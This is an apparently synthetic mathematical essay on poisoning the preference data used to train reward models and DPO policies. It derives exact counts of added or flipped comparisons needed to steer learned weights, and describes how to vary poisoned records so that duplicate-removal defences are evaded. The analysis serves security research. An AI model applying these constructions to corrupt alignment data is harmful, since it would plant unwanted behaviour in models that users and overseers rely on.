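# How many poisoned comparisons it takes to shift a linear preference model

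## Linear preference models and the ways their data can be altered

A preference model predicts which of two options a person will prefer. It learns from comparisons, each of which records the winner of one pair, and scores every option so that higher-scoring options tend to win. Companies that build language models fit preference models to human judgements of paired answers, and leaderboards use the same mathematics to rank competitors from head-to-head results. In a linear preference model, the score is a weighted sum of the option's features, and training finds the weights.

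Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. An attacker can change a preference model's weights by adding comparisons, flipping the recorded winner of existing ones, or deleting them. K is the number of comparisons the attacker adds, flips or deletes. The algebra that determines K can be followed by hand in an example with two features.

### From one comparison to a loss function

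Suppose that somebody asks how to descale a kettle and receives two answers. The longer answer rates 0.9 for correctness and 0.2 for brevity, the shorter one 0.5 and 0.5. An annotator prefers the longer answer. The feature difference z is the features of the preferred option minus those of the other, here

z = (0.9 − 0.5, 0.2 − 0.5) = (0.4, −0.3),

a vector of length 0.5. The wording of the answers plays no further part, since two comparisons with the same z have the same effect on a linear learner. B denotes the greatest length that a feature difference may have. If no feature vector is longer than 1, B is 2.

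Take the weights ω = (2, 1). The answers then score 2.0 and 1.5, and the gap of 0.5 equals z·ω. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such a gap into a probability:

P(first option preferred) = σ(z·ω), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A gap of 0.5 gives the longer answer a 62% chance of winning. For a comparison already on record, the logistic loss is −log σ(z·ω), about 0.47 here. It falls towards zero as the weights come to predict the recorded winner with confidence, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when they predict the wrong one. Over N comparisons the learner minimises

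L(ω) = −Σ log σ(zᵢ·ω) + (λ/2)‖ω‖².

The last term is the ridge penalty, and its coefficient λ sets how strongly the loss penalises large weights. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses attacks on exactly this loss.

A plain ranking is a special case. Give each item a feature vector with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else, so that an item's weight is its score. When item 1 of three beats item 3, z = (1, 0, −1). Every feature difference now has length √2 and entries that sum to zero, which means that adding the same constant to all the scores changes no prediction. (The pairs also form a graph with the items as its nodes, which matters for leaderboards.)

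### The design matrix and its singular values

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) collect the feature differences in a design matrix Φ with d rows, one per feature, and N columns, one per comparison. In their experiments with language models, d ranges from 3,072 to 5,120 and N from 3,820 to 160,800.

Suppose we add a second comparison, z₂ = (0.3, −0.4), in which an annotator again chose the more correct and less brief answer. Φ then has the rows (0.4, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.4). The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions. For Φ, they are the square roots of the eigenvalues of ΦΦᵀ. This product has 0.25 on its diagonal and −0.24 off it, so its eigenvalues are 0.49 and 0.01, and the singular values of Φ are 0.7 and 0.1.

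The larger one corresponds to the direction (1, −1), in which correctness rises as brevity falls, and the smaller one to (1, 1), in which both rise. Both annotators traded brevity for correctness, so the data contain much evidence about that trade and almost none about the value of having both.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which here is 2. If the second comparison had been a copy of the first, the rank would have been 1, and neither comparison would have covered one of the directions.

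The pseudo-inverse Φ⁺ takes a desired vector and gives coefficients, one per comparison, that combine the columns of Φ into that vector or as close to it as possible. If several sets of coefficients do equally well, it gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. It divides by each nonzero singular value and ignores the rest. In the example, Φ is square and of full rank, so Φ⁺ is the ordinary inverse. Building (0.1, −0.1) takes about 0.14 of each column. Building (0.1, 0.1), a vector of the same length, takes coefficients of 1 and −1, which are seven times as large because the singular value for the first direction is 0.7 and for the second is 0.1.

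Thin coverage can cause large errors even when no comparisons are poisoned. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the error of the fitted weights shrinks roughly as √(d/N), but their error measure weights each direction by its coverage in ΦΦᵀ/N, so the error can stay large along a direction with a tiny singular value. They also construct cases in which a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer falls short of the best expected reward by at least 0.1, however many comparisons the learner has.

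### The same problem in RLHF and in DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to comparisons and then optimises a policy, the rule by which a language model chooses its answers, against that reward. Zhu and colleagues take the features φ(s, a) of a prompt s and an answer a from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed, and set the reward to ω·φ(s, a). They hold the features fixed and fit only the last layer, which is a simplification, because in InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model and their main example, the features can also change while the reward model trains. The policy stage then maximises the reward minus β times the divergence from a reference policy μ, the policy from which training starts. The closed-form solution is π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s)·exp(ω·φ(s, a)/β), so an attacker who sets ω also sets the ideal policy, although a practical optimiser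 may not reach it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons with a cross-entropy loss and needs no separate reward model. Solving the closed form above for the reward gives β·log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Suppose the policy is log-linear, with π(a|s) proportional to exp(θ·ψ(s, a)) for some features ψ, and μ has the same form with weights θ_μ. The normalising constants then cancel too, and the difference in reward is β(θ − θ_μ)·Δψ, where Δψ is the difference between the two answers' features. Setting z = βΔψ and ω = θ − θ_μ gives the logistic problem already described. Nika and colleagues add a ridge penalty on the distance between θ and θ_μ, which shrinks θ towards the reference policy's weights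 instead of towards zero.

If features have length at most 1, a feature difference can be as long as 2 in the reward model but only 2β in DPO, which is 0.2 at β = 0.1, the value Kusaka and colleagues used for their DPO training. Substituting u = β(θ − θ_μ) turns the DPO loss into the reward-model loss with a penalty of λ/β² in place of λ. At β = 0.1, the same λ therefore regularises DPO a hundred times more heavily, so the numbers of poisoned comparisons needed to shift the two models at the same λ are not directly comparable.

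### When the learner ends at the target

The attacker wants the learner to end at a target weight vector, ω†. The gradient of the loss determines whether it does. Each comparison contributes −σ(−z·ω)z to the gradient, so training moves the weights along +z in proportion to σ(−z·ω), the probability that the current weights give to the outcome that did not occur. The vector σ(−z·ω)z is called the comparison's pull. It is weak when the weights already predict the recorded winner with confidence, and close to z when they confidently predict the loser.

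The logistic part of the loss is convex and the ridge penalty adds a curvature of λ in every direction. With λ above zero, then, the loss has one minimum, and its gradient vanishes there and nowhere else. Let g be the gradient of the honest, penalised loss at the target:

g = λω† − Σ σ(−zᵢ·ω†)zᵢ.

This is the residual gradient. The learner ends exactly at ω† if and only if the attacker's changes cancel it:

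(pulls of added comparisons) − (pulls of deleted comparisons) − (sum of z over flipped comparisons) = g,

with every pull taken at ω†.

Unlike an addition or deletion, a flip contributes its full feature difference to this equation, whatever the weights are. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove this for DPO with log-linear policies and show that it also holds for a linear reward. A flip replaces z with −z, which is equivalent to deleting the record and adding its reverse. This removes a pull of σ(−z·ω)z and adds a pull of −σ(z·ω)z. Since the two probabilities sum to 1, the total pull changes by −z and the gradient by +z.

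For numbers, take the two kettle comparisons with λ = 0.1. The honest learner ends at about (1.66, −1.66). Let the attacker want ω† = (1, 2), weights that reward both features and brevity most. The second comparison, z₂ = (0.3, −0.4), has a gap of −0.5 at the target, which gives these values:

| Action on z₂ | Change in the total pull at ω† | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | −σ(−z₂·ω†)z₂ | (−0.187, 0.249) |
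| Add its reverse, −z₂ | −σ(z₂·ω†)z₂ | (−0.113, 0.151) |
| Flip it | −z₂ | (−0.300, 0.400) |

Deleting a comparison that contradicts the target always achieves more than half of what a flip achieves, and adding its reverse always achieves less than half. Additions are weaker because the added comparison is already consistent with the target, so its pull there is small. Making z longer helps only up to a point, because the product of an added pull with ω† never exceeds a constant ξ_max of about 0.278. However, the attacker can choose z and add it repeatedly, whereas flips and deletions are limited to the columns already in Φ.

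The residual gradient in the example is g = (−0.307, 0.614). Two comparisons allow four patterns of flips, which change the pull by (0, 0), (−0.4, 0.3), (−0.3, 0.4) or (−0.7, 0.7). None of these equals g, so no set of flips reaches the target exactly. Flipping z₂ alone comes closest and leaves a residual of length 0.214. Yang and colleagues show that the distance from the learned weights to the target is at most the length of the residual divided by the smallest curvature of the loss. That curvature is at least λ, so the distance here is at most 2.14. Retraining gives weights of about (0.49, 0.49), which are 1.60 from the target.

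The singular values and the ridge penalty λ together determine which directions are easiest to shift the solution in. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the honest solution by a small distance δ along a direction with singular value s. Let w, which is at most 1/4, be the slope of σ at the honest solution, taken as equal for all comparisons. The residual gradient is then about (λ + ws²)δ. An attacker who adds comparisons can aim them straight along the direction, so directions with small s are easier to shift. An attacker who flips comparisons has to build the shift from existing columns, which means dividing the gradient by s. If flips can be fractional, the vector of flips has a length of about (λ/s + ws)δ. Directions with small s are again easier to shift under a weak penalty, because the second term dominates, but they become harder under a stronger one. For singular values 0.7 and 0.1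 with w = 1/4, the order reverses at λ = 0.0175.

The argument requires a positive penalty and a linear model. Without the penalty, the loss on the honest kettle data has no minimum, because scaling up the weights (1, −1) always lowers it. Kusaka and colleagues, whose loss has no ridge term, instead use the expected loss under given label probabilities and assume that the columns of Φ span every possible feature difference. For a neural policy, Yang and colleagues find that a flip still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, but that amount depends on the weights, and the loss may have many stationary points. Cancelling the gradient at the target therefore no longer guarantees that training ends there.

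### What the attacker is after, and what the attacker knows

Producing an exact weight vector is the most demanding goal, but it is the easiest to analyse because it reduces the attack to the single equation above. An attacker often doesn't need an exact vector, since different rewards can produce the same policy. Kusaka and colleagues point out that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the policy unchanged.

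Nika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the learned policy's answer probabilities differ from the target policy's by at most ε in total, averaged over prompts. For log-linear policies, Yang and colleagues use a sufficient condition from that analysis, that the learned weights lie within ε/(2√d) of the target's, where d is the number of weights. This condition is strict when d is in the thousands, because the allowed distance shrinks as d grows.

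Making one option score above another is easier still, because any weights on the correct side of a plane will do it. In the kettle example, the single flip of z₂ missed the target by 1.60, but it moved the score gap in the second pair from about 1.16 to about −0.05, so the answer the annotator preferred now scores slightly lower. When RLHF runs without regularization towards the reference policy, the optimal policy always picks the highest-scoring action, and Nika and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a set of inequalities between the scores of options.

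If a given number of comparisons is enough to plant an exact vector, it is also enough to achieve any looser goal that the vector satisfies. But even if K flips provably cannot plant the vector, an attacker may still be able to reverse an order with K flips.

Published analyses assume a well-informed attacker. Nika and colleagues assume the attacker knows the honest dataset, the reference policy and the learning algorithm, and can find a pair of options with any desired feature difference. For a language model, this means writing an answer whose features differ from another answer's by a chosen vector, which is much harder than choosing the vector. Yang and colleagues assume the attacker has access to the feature map but can only flip labels in a fixed dataset. Kusaka and colleagues assume the attacker is an annotator who sees the labelled data and can change labels but not prompts or answers.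 In their theory, the annotator can also adjust the probability of a label continuously, whereas a real annotator has to flip whole labels. An attacker with less knowledge or freedom than an analysis assumes may need more comparisons than the upper bounds in that analysis, but the lower bounds still apply if the learner and the goal are the same.

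## Fixing a chosen model when the attacker writes every comparison

When the attacker writes the whole dataset, there are no honest comparisons to outweigh. The design matrix Φ is empty, so its singular values don't affect the result. The residual gradient reduces to λω†, and the attacker only has to counteract the ridge penalty to reach the target weights. Few real attackers have this much control, but in this case the number of poisoned comparisons needed can be calculated exactly.

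In *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, Liu and Zhu (2015) asked how few training examples a teacher needs to make a learner end at exact weights, if the teacher knows the learning algorithm and can invent any example. They call this minimum the teaching dimension, and they point out that a poisoning attacker is a teacher with a harmful target. Nika and colleagues extend the result to comparisons.

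### Deriving the count

Without honest data, the learner ends at ω† if and only if the pulls of the K added comparisons sum to λω†:

Σ σ(−zₖ·ω†)zₖ = λω†.

Take the dot product of both sides with ω†, and write tₖ for zₖ·ω†, the score gap of comparison k at the target. Then

Σ tₖ/(1 + e^(tₖ)) = λ‖ω†‖².

Each term on the left has a maximum, because the pull fades as the gap grows. Setting the derivative of t/(1 + e^t) to zero gives (t − 1)e^t = 1, so t ≈ 1.278. At that point the function equals t − 1, so the maximum, ξ_max, is about 0.278. In a comparison that reaches this maximum, the recorded winner has a 78% chance of winning under the target weights.

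K terms of at most ξ_max each give λ‖ω†‖² ≤ Kξ_max, so the attacker needs at least λ‖ω†‖²/ξ_max comparisons.

Identical comparisons attain this bound. Round λ‖ω†‖²/ξ_max up to a whole number K and find an x with x/(1 + e^x) = λ‖ω†‖²/K, which exists because the right-hand side is no greater than ξ_max. The attacker then writes K copies of z = xω†/‖ω†‖². Each copy has a pull of λω†/K at the target, so together they cancel the penalty and the learner ends at ω†. Liu and Zhu prove both halves, which makes the exact count

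K = ⌈λ‖ω†‖²/ξ_max⌉,

where the brackets stand for rounding up.

For a target of length 3 and λ = 1, the ratio is 9/0.278 ≈ 32.3, so the attacker needs 33 comparisons, each with a feature difference of length about 0.35. At λ = 0.1, four comparisons are enough. The count is proportional to λ and to the square of the target's length.

The number of features, d, doesn't appear in the result because the penalty holds the model's weights at zero in every direction perpendicular to ω†, so the attacker needs no comparisons for those directions. Without a penalty, ω† is the unique minimum only if the feature differences span all d dimensions and some weighted sum of them, with all coefficients positive, equals zero. This takes at least d + 1 comparisons, some of which must contradict the target.

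The logistic loss also raises the number of comparisons the attacker needs. Under the hinge loss of a support vector machine, a comparison keeps its full weight in the gradient until its gap reaches 1, so it can contribute as much as 1 to the sum. Liu and Zhu show that such a learner needs ⌈λ‖ω†‖²⌉ examples, which is 9 in the case where the logistic learner needs 33.

The attacker can vary the 33 records, which would be easy to spot if they were identical, without needing more of them. To do this, the attacker adds to each z a vector uₖ perpendicular to ω†, with the uₖ chosen to sum to zero. The gaps stay the same, the effects of the added vectors cancel, and the learner still ends at ω†. With B = 2, each uₖ can be more than five times as long as the component of z along ω†. A defence that only removes duplicates would therefore not raise the number of records the attacker needs.

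The limit B matters when the target ω† is short, because a gap of 1.278 requires B‖ω†‖ to be at least 1.278. Nika and colleagues impose this requirement in their general theorem as a condition on the discount factor, which bounds the norm of a multi-step trajectory's features. For single answers with B = 2, the requirement holds if ‖ω†‖ is at least 0.64. When B‖ω†‖ is below 1.278, the count uses the value of t/(1 + e^t) at t = B‖ω†‖ instead of ξ_max.

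### One comparison fixes every ordering

Most of the 33 comparisons are needed to match the length of the target weight vector. A linear model's ranking of any set of options depends only on the direction of its weight vector, since doubling every weight doubles every score gap without reversing any. Liu and Zhu make a similar point about classifiers, where a single example is enough to teach a decision boundary through the origin because the teacher may aim for a scaled-down copy of the target.

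For a preference model, a single comparison with z pointing along ω† gives the learner weights cω† for some positive c, whatever λ is. Because c is positive, the learner ranks every pair of options exactly as the target would. At λ = 1, the longest weights one comparison can produce have length √0.278, or about 0.53, which is about a sixth of the target's length in the example. A stronger penalty shrinks c without changing the ranking.

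Length matters when a later step depends on the size of score gaps, as the policy does in RLHF with a reference policy μ. If μ gives two answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the policy chooses the higher-scoring answer 99% of the time when the gap is 0.46 and 62% of the time when it is 0.05.

### Summed and averaged losses

These counts assume that the learner adds up the loss over comparisons, as Liu and Zhu and Nika and colleagues do. Suppose instead that it divides the sum by K before adding the penalty. The condition for ending at ω† becomes

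(1/K) Σ σ(−zₖ·ω†)zₖ = λω†,

and the dot product with ω† gives λ‖ω†‖² ≤ ξ_max. K has cancelled. An averaged loss with penalty λ is equivalent to a summed loss with penalty Kλ, so every comparison that the attacker adds brings its own share of extra penalty.

With averaging, the attacker can reach only targets no longer than √(ξ_max/λ), which is 0.53 at λ = 1 and 1.67 at λ = 0.1. A target of length 3 is out of reach at both values, even with a million comparisons, but a single comparison is enough once λ falls to 0.031. For the same λ and target, an attack can take 33 comparisons under one convention and be impossible under another, so a count means little unless the convention is stated. Averaging doesn't protect the ranking, though, because one comparison still sets the direction.

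### From weights to a target policy

An attacker usually has a target policy π† in mind and must find weights that produce it. In Corollary 4.1, Nika and colleagues consider RLHF without a reference policy (β = 0), where the learner's policy always picks the highest-scoring answer. There are S prompts, each with A possible answers.

The matrix M has one column for each answer that π† does not choose. Each column is the feature vector of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, so M has d rows and S(A − 1) columns. In a task with several steps, each column is instead the average features of π† minus those of a variant that acts differently in one state. By an earlier result, π† is optimal if it beats all these variants. Requiring π† to beat every alternative by at least ε′ gives Mᵀω ≥ ε′, with one inequality per column. The smaller the norm of a weight vector ω that satisfies these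 inequalities, the fewer comparisons the attacker needs.

Suppose one prompt has three answers and two features, tone (from −1 for casual to 1 for formal) and accuracy. The attacker wants the answer with features (0, 0.1) to beat rivals at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The columns of M are (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1). Any weight on tone helps one of the rivals, so the chosen answer must win on accuracy, where its lead is 0.1. A margin of 0.3 requires an accuracy weight of 3. The target is therefore (0, 3), which takes 33 comparisons at λ = 1.

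The singular values of M are 1.41 and 0.14, and the small one belongs to the accuracy direction. In general, if every margin holds with equality, then σ_min(M)‖ω†‖ ≤ ε′√(SA), where σ_min(M) is the smallest singular value of M. Substituting this length into the count gives the bound in the corollary:

K ≤ ⌈(ε′)²λSA/(ξ_max σ_min²(M))⌉.

In the example the bound is 49. It exceeds 33 because it uses SA = 3 where M has two columns.

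A small σ_min(M) forces a long weight vector only when the attacker has to win along the poorly covered direction. If the chosen answer moves to (0, 1) and the rivals to (−0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0), the singular values and the bound stay the same, but the chosen answer now leads by 1 on accuracy. Weights of (0, 0.3) then achieve the margin, and the attacker can produce them with one comparison.

When β = 0, Nika and colleagues need only some margin ε′ above zero for π† to be the unique optimum, and their bound falls with the square of ε′. Since the direction of the weights determines which answer wins, one comparison is enough to install any deterministic policy that a linear reward can favour. The bound grows with S, A and 1/σ_min² because the attacker must reach a chosen margin.

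### When the closed-form target fails

Nika and colleagues give a formula for the target, ω† = M(MᵀM)⁺ε′. Here ε′ is a vector that repeats the margin. If the columns of M are linearly independent, the formula meets every margin exactly. But M can have at most d independent columns, and for a language model d is a few thousand, far fewer than the number of combinations of prompts and rejected answers. The equations Mᵀω = ε′ then usually have no solution, and the formula returns the least-squares fit, which may miss some margins or even reverse the order of two answers.

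The formula fails in the following small case. Let the chosen answer have features (0.5, 0) and its three rivals (−0.5, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (0.4, 0.1). The columns of M are then (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.1, −0.1). The formula gives weights of about (1.10, 1.58)ε′, under which the chosen answer leads the first two rivals by 1.10ε′ and 0.79ε′ but trails the third by 0.05ε′. A dataset built from these weights would make the model choose the third rival. The shortest weight vector that satisfies all three inequalities is (12, 2)ε′.

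At ε′ = 0.3 and λ = 1, reaching the true target takes 48 comparisons, while reaching the formula's target takes 2 and the corollary's bound is 5. The bound is still a correct upper limit on the size of the smallest successful attack, but only because a single comparison along (12, 2) already puts the chosen answer first. It does not limit the number of comparisons needed to achieve the margin.

The error is in the step of the proof that replaces every inequality with an equality. At the shortest feasible weights, only some of the inequalities hold with equality, and in this example the first rival trails by twelve times the required margin. A footnote in the paper requires only that the inequalities be consistent, which they are here, but the formula is valid only if the equations are consistent. Minimising ‖ω‖² subject to Mᵀω ≥ ε′, a standard quadratic programme, and using the length of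 the solution in the count corrects the error.

### Distance from the reference policy in DPO

With a reference policy μ and β above zero, the target weights ω† have to reproduce the probabilities of the target policy π†. Nika and colleagues choose ω† so that the reward equals β·log(π†/μ). Their Corollary 4.3 then gives the same count, ⌈λ‖ω†‖²/ξ_max⌉, as an upper bound. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, one such ω† is β(θ† − θ_μ), where θ† and θ_μ are the weights of the target and reference policies.

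For DPO, write D for the distance ‖θ† − θ_μ‖. The penalty pulls towards θ_μ, so the condition for ending at θ† is

β Σ σ(−tₖ)Δψₖ = λ(θ† − θ_μ), with tₖ = β(θ† − θ_μ)·Δψₖ.

Taking the dot product of both sides with θ† − θ_μ turns the left side into the same sum of t/(1 + e^t) as before and the right side into λD². The attacker therefore needs ⌈λD²/ξ_max⌉ comparisons, where D, the target's distance from the reference policy, replaces the target's length. This count doesn't depend on β, because the attacker can make up for a small β by writing answers whose features differ more.

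That works only until the feature differences reach their maximum length. If features have length at most 1, no gap can exceed 2βD. For D = 3 and λ = 1, the attacker needs 33 comparisons for any β above about 0.18, 43 at β = 0.1, and 310 at β = 0.01, which is close to λD/β. A small β therefore protects the DPO learner somewhat, provided the attacker cannot write answers with longer feature differences.

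When DPO and RLHF share features and there is no honest data, the distance between π† and μ has little effect on their relative susceptibility. Nika and colleagues conclude instead that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as that distance grows. The RLHF count is λβ²D²/ξ_max before rounding, so DPO needs 1/β² times as many comparisons at every distance, as long as feature lengths don't bind. At D = 3, β = 0.1 and λ = 1, a single comparison installs the target through RLHF. The difference between the counts comes entirely from DPO's heavier regularisation at the same λ.

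Theorem 5.3 allows the attacker some tolerance. If any policy weights within a radius r of θ† will do, the cheapest choice is the point of that ball nearest to θ_μ, at a distance of D − r. The number of comparisons is then

2⌈λ(D − r)²/(2ξ_max)⌉.

(This is the point derived in the theorem's proof. The theorem as printed defines a different one.) The formula rounds to an even number because it follows a construction that Liu and Zhu use for learners with an unpenalised bias term, which need matched positive and negative examples. DPO with a log-linear reference policy has no such term. For D − r = 3 and λ = 1, the formula gives 34, but 33 identical comparisons are enough.

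Nika and colleagues use this expression for both an upper and a lower bound, but with different radii. The attacker's real tolerance, ε, applies to answer probabilities. For the upper bound, r must be small enough that every policy in the ball is within ε of π†. For the lower bound, r must be large enough that the ball contains every policy within ε of π†. The larger radius gives a smaller count, and the true count lies between the two bounds.

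The gap between them can be wide. Take two answers whose probabilities are σ(θ) and σ(−θ), with θ_μ = 0, θ† = 8, λ = 1 and β large enough not to affect the counts. Reaching θ† exactly takes 230 comparisons. If the two probabilities may be off by 0.02 in total, the attacker can stop at θ = 4.56, which takes only 75. The upper bound is still 230, because it uses the fact that probabilities change by at most twice the change in weights, which gives a radius of only 0.01. The lower bound needs a finite ball containing every θ within the tolerance, and none exists here because every θ above 8 is within it. The constant in the theorem that links the two radii is positive only if the weights stay within a bounded region.

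### Targets that no data can produce

If the loss is summed, the penalty is positive and the attacker can choose any feature differences, the attacker can make the model learn any weight vector. The attacker is still limited by which policies the weights can express and which comparisons the attacker can write.

If the chosen answer in the tone example had no lead on accuracy, it would sit at (0, 0), halfway between its rivals. Its score would then be the average of theirs under any weights, so it could never be the unique winner. The same problem arises whenever some weighted average of the columns of M is zero. The attacker also cannot produce a randomised policy when β = 0. When β is positive and μ gives every answer some probability, the attacker cannot produce a deterministic policy exactly, but Nika and colleagues show that the attacker can get as close as desired by scaling up suitable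 weights.

In a plain ranking, the attacker can only name two items and a winner in each comparison. Each comparison's pull has entries that sum to zero, so the learned scores also sum to zero, but this does not limit the attacker. The need for whole-number counts is more restrictive. Each finite list of wins and losses produces one set of scores, and there are only countably many such lists, so the attacker cannot match most targets exactly. The attacker can still approximate them by recording wins and losses for each pair in the proportions that the target predicts, and more records allow a closer approximation.

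Attacks on rewards have a comparable boundary. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) study learners that act over many episodes in a linear Markov decision process, a multi-step task whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The attacker alters the rewards the learner observes. They call a task attackable if the attacker can make the learner follow the target policy in nearly every episode while the total size of the changes grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

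Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues test whether a task is attackable by solving a convex quadratic programme. It searches for altered reward weights, within a limit on length, that maximise the margin by which the target action's long-run value exceeds that of every other action in each state the target policy visits. The rewards of the target actions themselves must stay unchanged, because the learner will take those actions almost every time and the attacker would have to keep altering their rewards in every episode. The task is attackable if and only if the best margin is positive. Otherwise they call it intrinsically robust, meaning that even a standard learner with no defences can be moved only by an amount of tampering proportional to the number of episodes. They also apply the test to linear approximations of more complex environments, but caution that the result may not hold for the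 environments themselves.

A one-step task shows how their attacker is more constrained than one who writes every comparison. Suppose the target action has features (0.4, 0) and reward 0.3, and its rival has features (0.8, 0) and reward 0.6. A linear model always gives the rival twice the target's reward, so with the target's reward fixed at 0.3, the best margin is −0.3 and the task is robust to reward poisoning. If the rival's second feature were 0.3, a negative weight on it could lower the rival's apparent reward to 0.24, and the attack would succeed. Because an attacker who writes every comparison doesn't have to preserve any true reward, one comparison along (−1, 0) can make both scores negative and put the target action first, even in the robust task.

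## Adding comparisons to an existing honest dataset

An attacker who can only add comparisons to a dataset that honest annotators have filled cannot stop the learner from training on the honest records too. Those records still pull on the weights at the target ω†, so the attacker has to cancel the whole residual gradient g and not just the penalty:

Σ σ(−zₖ·ω†)zₖ = g, summed over the K added comparisons.

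In the kettle example, g was (−0.307, 0.614), and no pattern of flips could cancel it. Adding four copies of z = (−0.23, 0.46) cancels it exactly, so the learner ends at ω† = (1, 2). Each copy records a preference for a briefer and less correct answer.

### Two lower bounds

The dot product with ω† works as it did for the empty dataset: each added comparison contributes at most ξ_max, about 0.278, so

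K ≥ g·ω†/ξ_max.

Call this the gap bound. A second bound comes from comparing lengths. Each pull is a vector no longer than B multiplied by a probability below 1, so K pulls add up to a vector shorter than KB. This gives the length bound,

K ≥ ‖g‖/B.

Suppose 1,000 honest comparisons each have a gap of −2 at the target, so the target weights give the recorded winner only a 12% chance of winning. Each one adds 2σ(2), or 1.76, to g·ω†, and each of the attacker's comparisons offsets at most 0.278. The attacker therefore needs about 6.3 comparisons for every honest one, or about 6,300, plus another λ‖ω†‖²/ξ_max to offset the penalty.

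Honest comparisons that agree with the target help the attacker, but only slightly. A comparison with a gap of +2 reduces g·ω† by 0.24. If half of the 1,000 honest comparisons had this gap, the gap bound would still be 2,735.

Shrinking the target makes every gap smaller, so the gap bound falls towards zero. The length bound does not, because each honest comparison still pulls with about half its length when the weights are near zero. For example, suppose all 1,000 honest comparisons have length 2 and point directly away from the target, B = 2, and the penalty is negligible. The two bounds are then equal when the target's length is ξ_max/B, or about 0.14.

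| Length of ω† | Gap bound | Length bound | Exact count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,327 | 881 | 6,327 |
| 0.5 | 2,626 | 732 | 2,719 |
| 0.1 | 395 | 550 | 1,222 |
| 0.01 | 37 | 506 | 1,021 |

The exact counts, given by a formula derived below, approach 1,000 as the target shrinks, because adding one reversed copy of each honest comparison returns the weights to zero. An attacker who only wants to reverse the ranking needs only 1,001 comparisons. Without honest data, one comparison was enough, so the honest data protects the ranking as well as the exact weights.

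### Aiming the added comparisons

In Theorem 4.1, Nika and colleagues state that adding ⌈|g·ω†|/ξ_max⌉ identical comparisons along ω† is enough to make the model learn the target ω†. This is true if g and ω† are parallel, which is always the case when the dataset starts empty but usually not when it already contains honest data.

If ω† = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), the formula gives four comparisons. Four copies along ω† can produce a total pull of (1, 0), but this leaves (0, 1) uncancelled, so the learner does not end at ω†. More copies would not help because none of them pulls on the second feature.

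Pointing the comparisons along g repairs the construction. Let z = tg/(g·ω†), so that its gap at the target is t. The pull of K copies is then

K · t/(1 + e^t) · g/(g·ω†),

which equals g when t/(1 + e^t) = g·ω†/K. In the example, four copies of about (0.81, 0.81) have a total pull of (1, 1). The count is the same as before, and it matches the gap bound. The proof of the lemma behind Theorem 4.1 does in fact use comparisons along g, although the lemma and the theorem both print ω†.

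The repair is limited because it requires very long comparisons when g is nearly perpendicular to ω†. For g = (0.1, 5) and the same target, the formula gives one comparison, but its length would have to be about 11.3. For g = (0, 5), the formula gives zero comparisons, although the learner is not yet at the target. The theorem includes a condition that keeps feature differences within their allowed length, but that condition applies to comparisons along ω†.

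If an attacker can write any feature difference of length up to B, the number of poisoned comparisons needed can be calculated exactly. The calculation relies on the fact that K different comparisons can never achieve more than K copies of a single well-chosen one. Let p be the pull of a comparison and let q = p·ω†. Since p points along z, z = cp for some number c, and the definition of the pull gives c = 1 + e^(cq). The attacker can therefore produce a pull if q ≤ ξ_max and ‖p‖ ≤ B/c(q), where c(q) is the smaller solution. The function 1/c(q) is concave, because writing v for 1/c gives q = v·ln((1 − v)/v), which is concave and decreasing over the relevant range and so has a concave inverse. The pulls the attacker can produce therefore form a convex set, which also contains the average of any K of them. K copies of the comparison with that average pull have the same total effect as the K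 original comparisons.

The attacker thus only needs the longest available pull in the direction of g. Let a = g·ω†/‖g‖, the component of the target along g. The exact count is

- ⌈g·ω†/ξ_max⌉ if Ba is at least 1.278, and
- ⌈‖g‖(1 + e^(Ba))/B⌉ otherwise.

With B = 2, the count is 6 for g = (0.1, 5) and 5 for g = (0, 5). When g is perpendicular to the target, the count is twice the length bound. It approaches the length bound only when g points strongly against the target, because the added comparisons then contradict the target and keep nearly their full pull.

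### Distance, coverage and the size of the dataset

The residual gradient is zero at the honest optimum, ω̄, and grows as the target moves away from it. For a small shift δ = ω† − ω̄,

g ≈ Hδ, with H = ΦWΦᵀ + λI.

H is the curvature of the honest loss. W is a diagonal matrix with one logistic weight per comparison, σ(zᵢ·ω̄)(1 − σ(zᵢ·ω̄)), which is at most 1/4. The relation is exact for any shift if H is averaged along the straight line from ω̄ to ω†.

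When the logistic weights all equal w, this reduces to the earlier λ + ws² for a direction with singular value s.

Suppose 10,000 honest comparisons have two features, and the covariance matrix ΦΦᵀ/N has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.001. The singular values of Φ are about 71 and 3.2. With λ = 1 and w about 1/4, the curvatures are 1,251 and 3.5. For a shift of length 1 and B = 2, the length bound is 626 comparisons along the well-covered direction and 2 along the poorly covered one.

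The exact counts also depend on where the target lies. If the honest optimum is at zero, the shift equals the target, and the counts are about 4,490 and 13.

Both curvatures grow with N as long as the new honest comparisons resemble the old ones. At a million honest comparisons, the length bounds are 62,501 and 126. The attacker's share of the data stays at about 6% for one direction and 0.01% for the other. Honest data add nothing to the curvature in a direction that no honest comparison covers, so a unit shift there takes four poisoned comparisons at λ = 1, regardless of the dataset's size.

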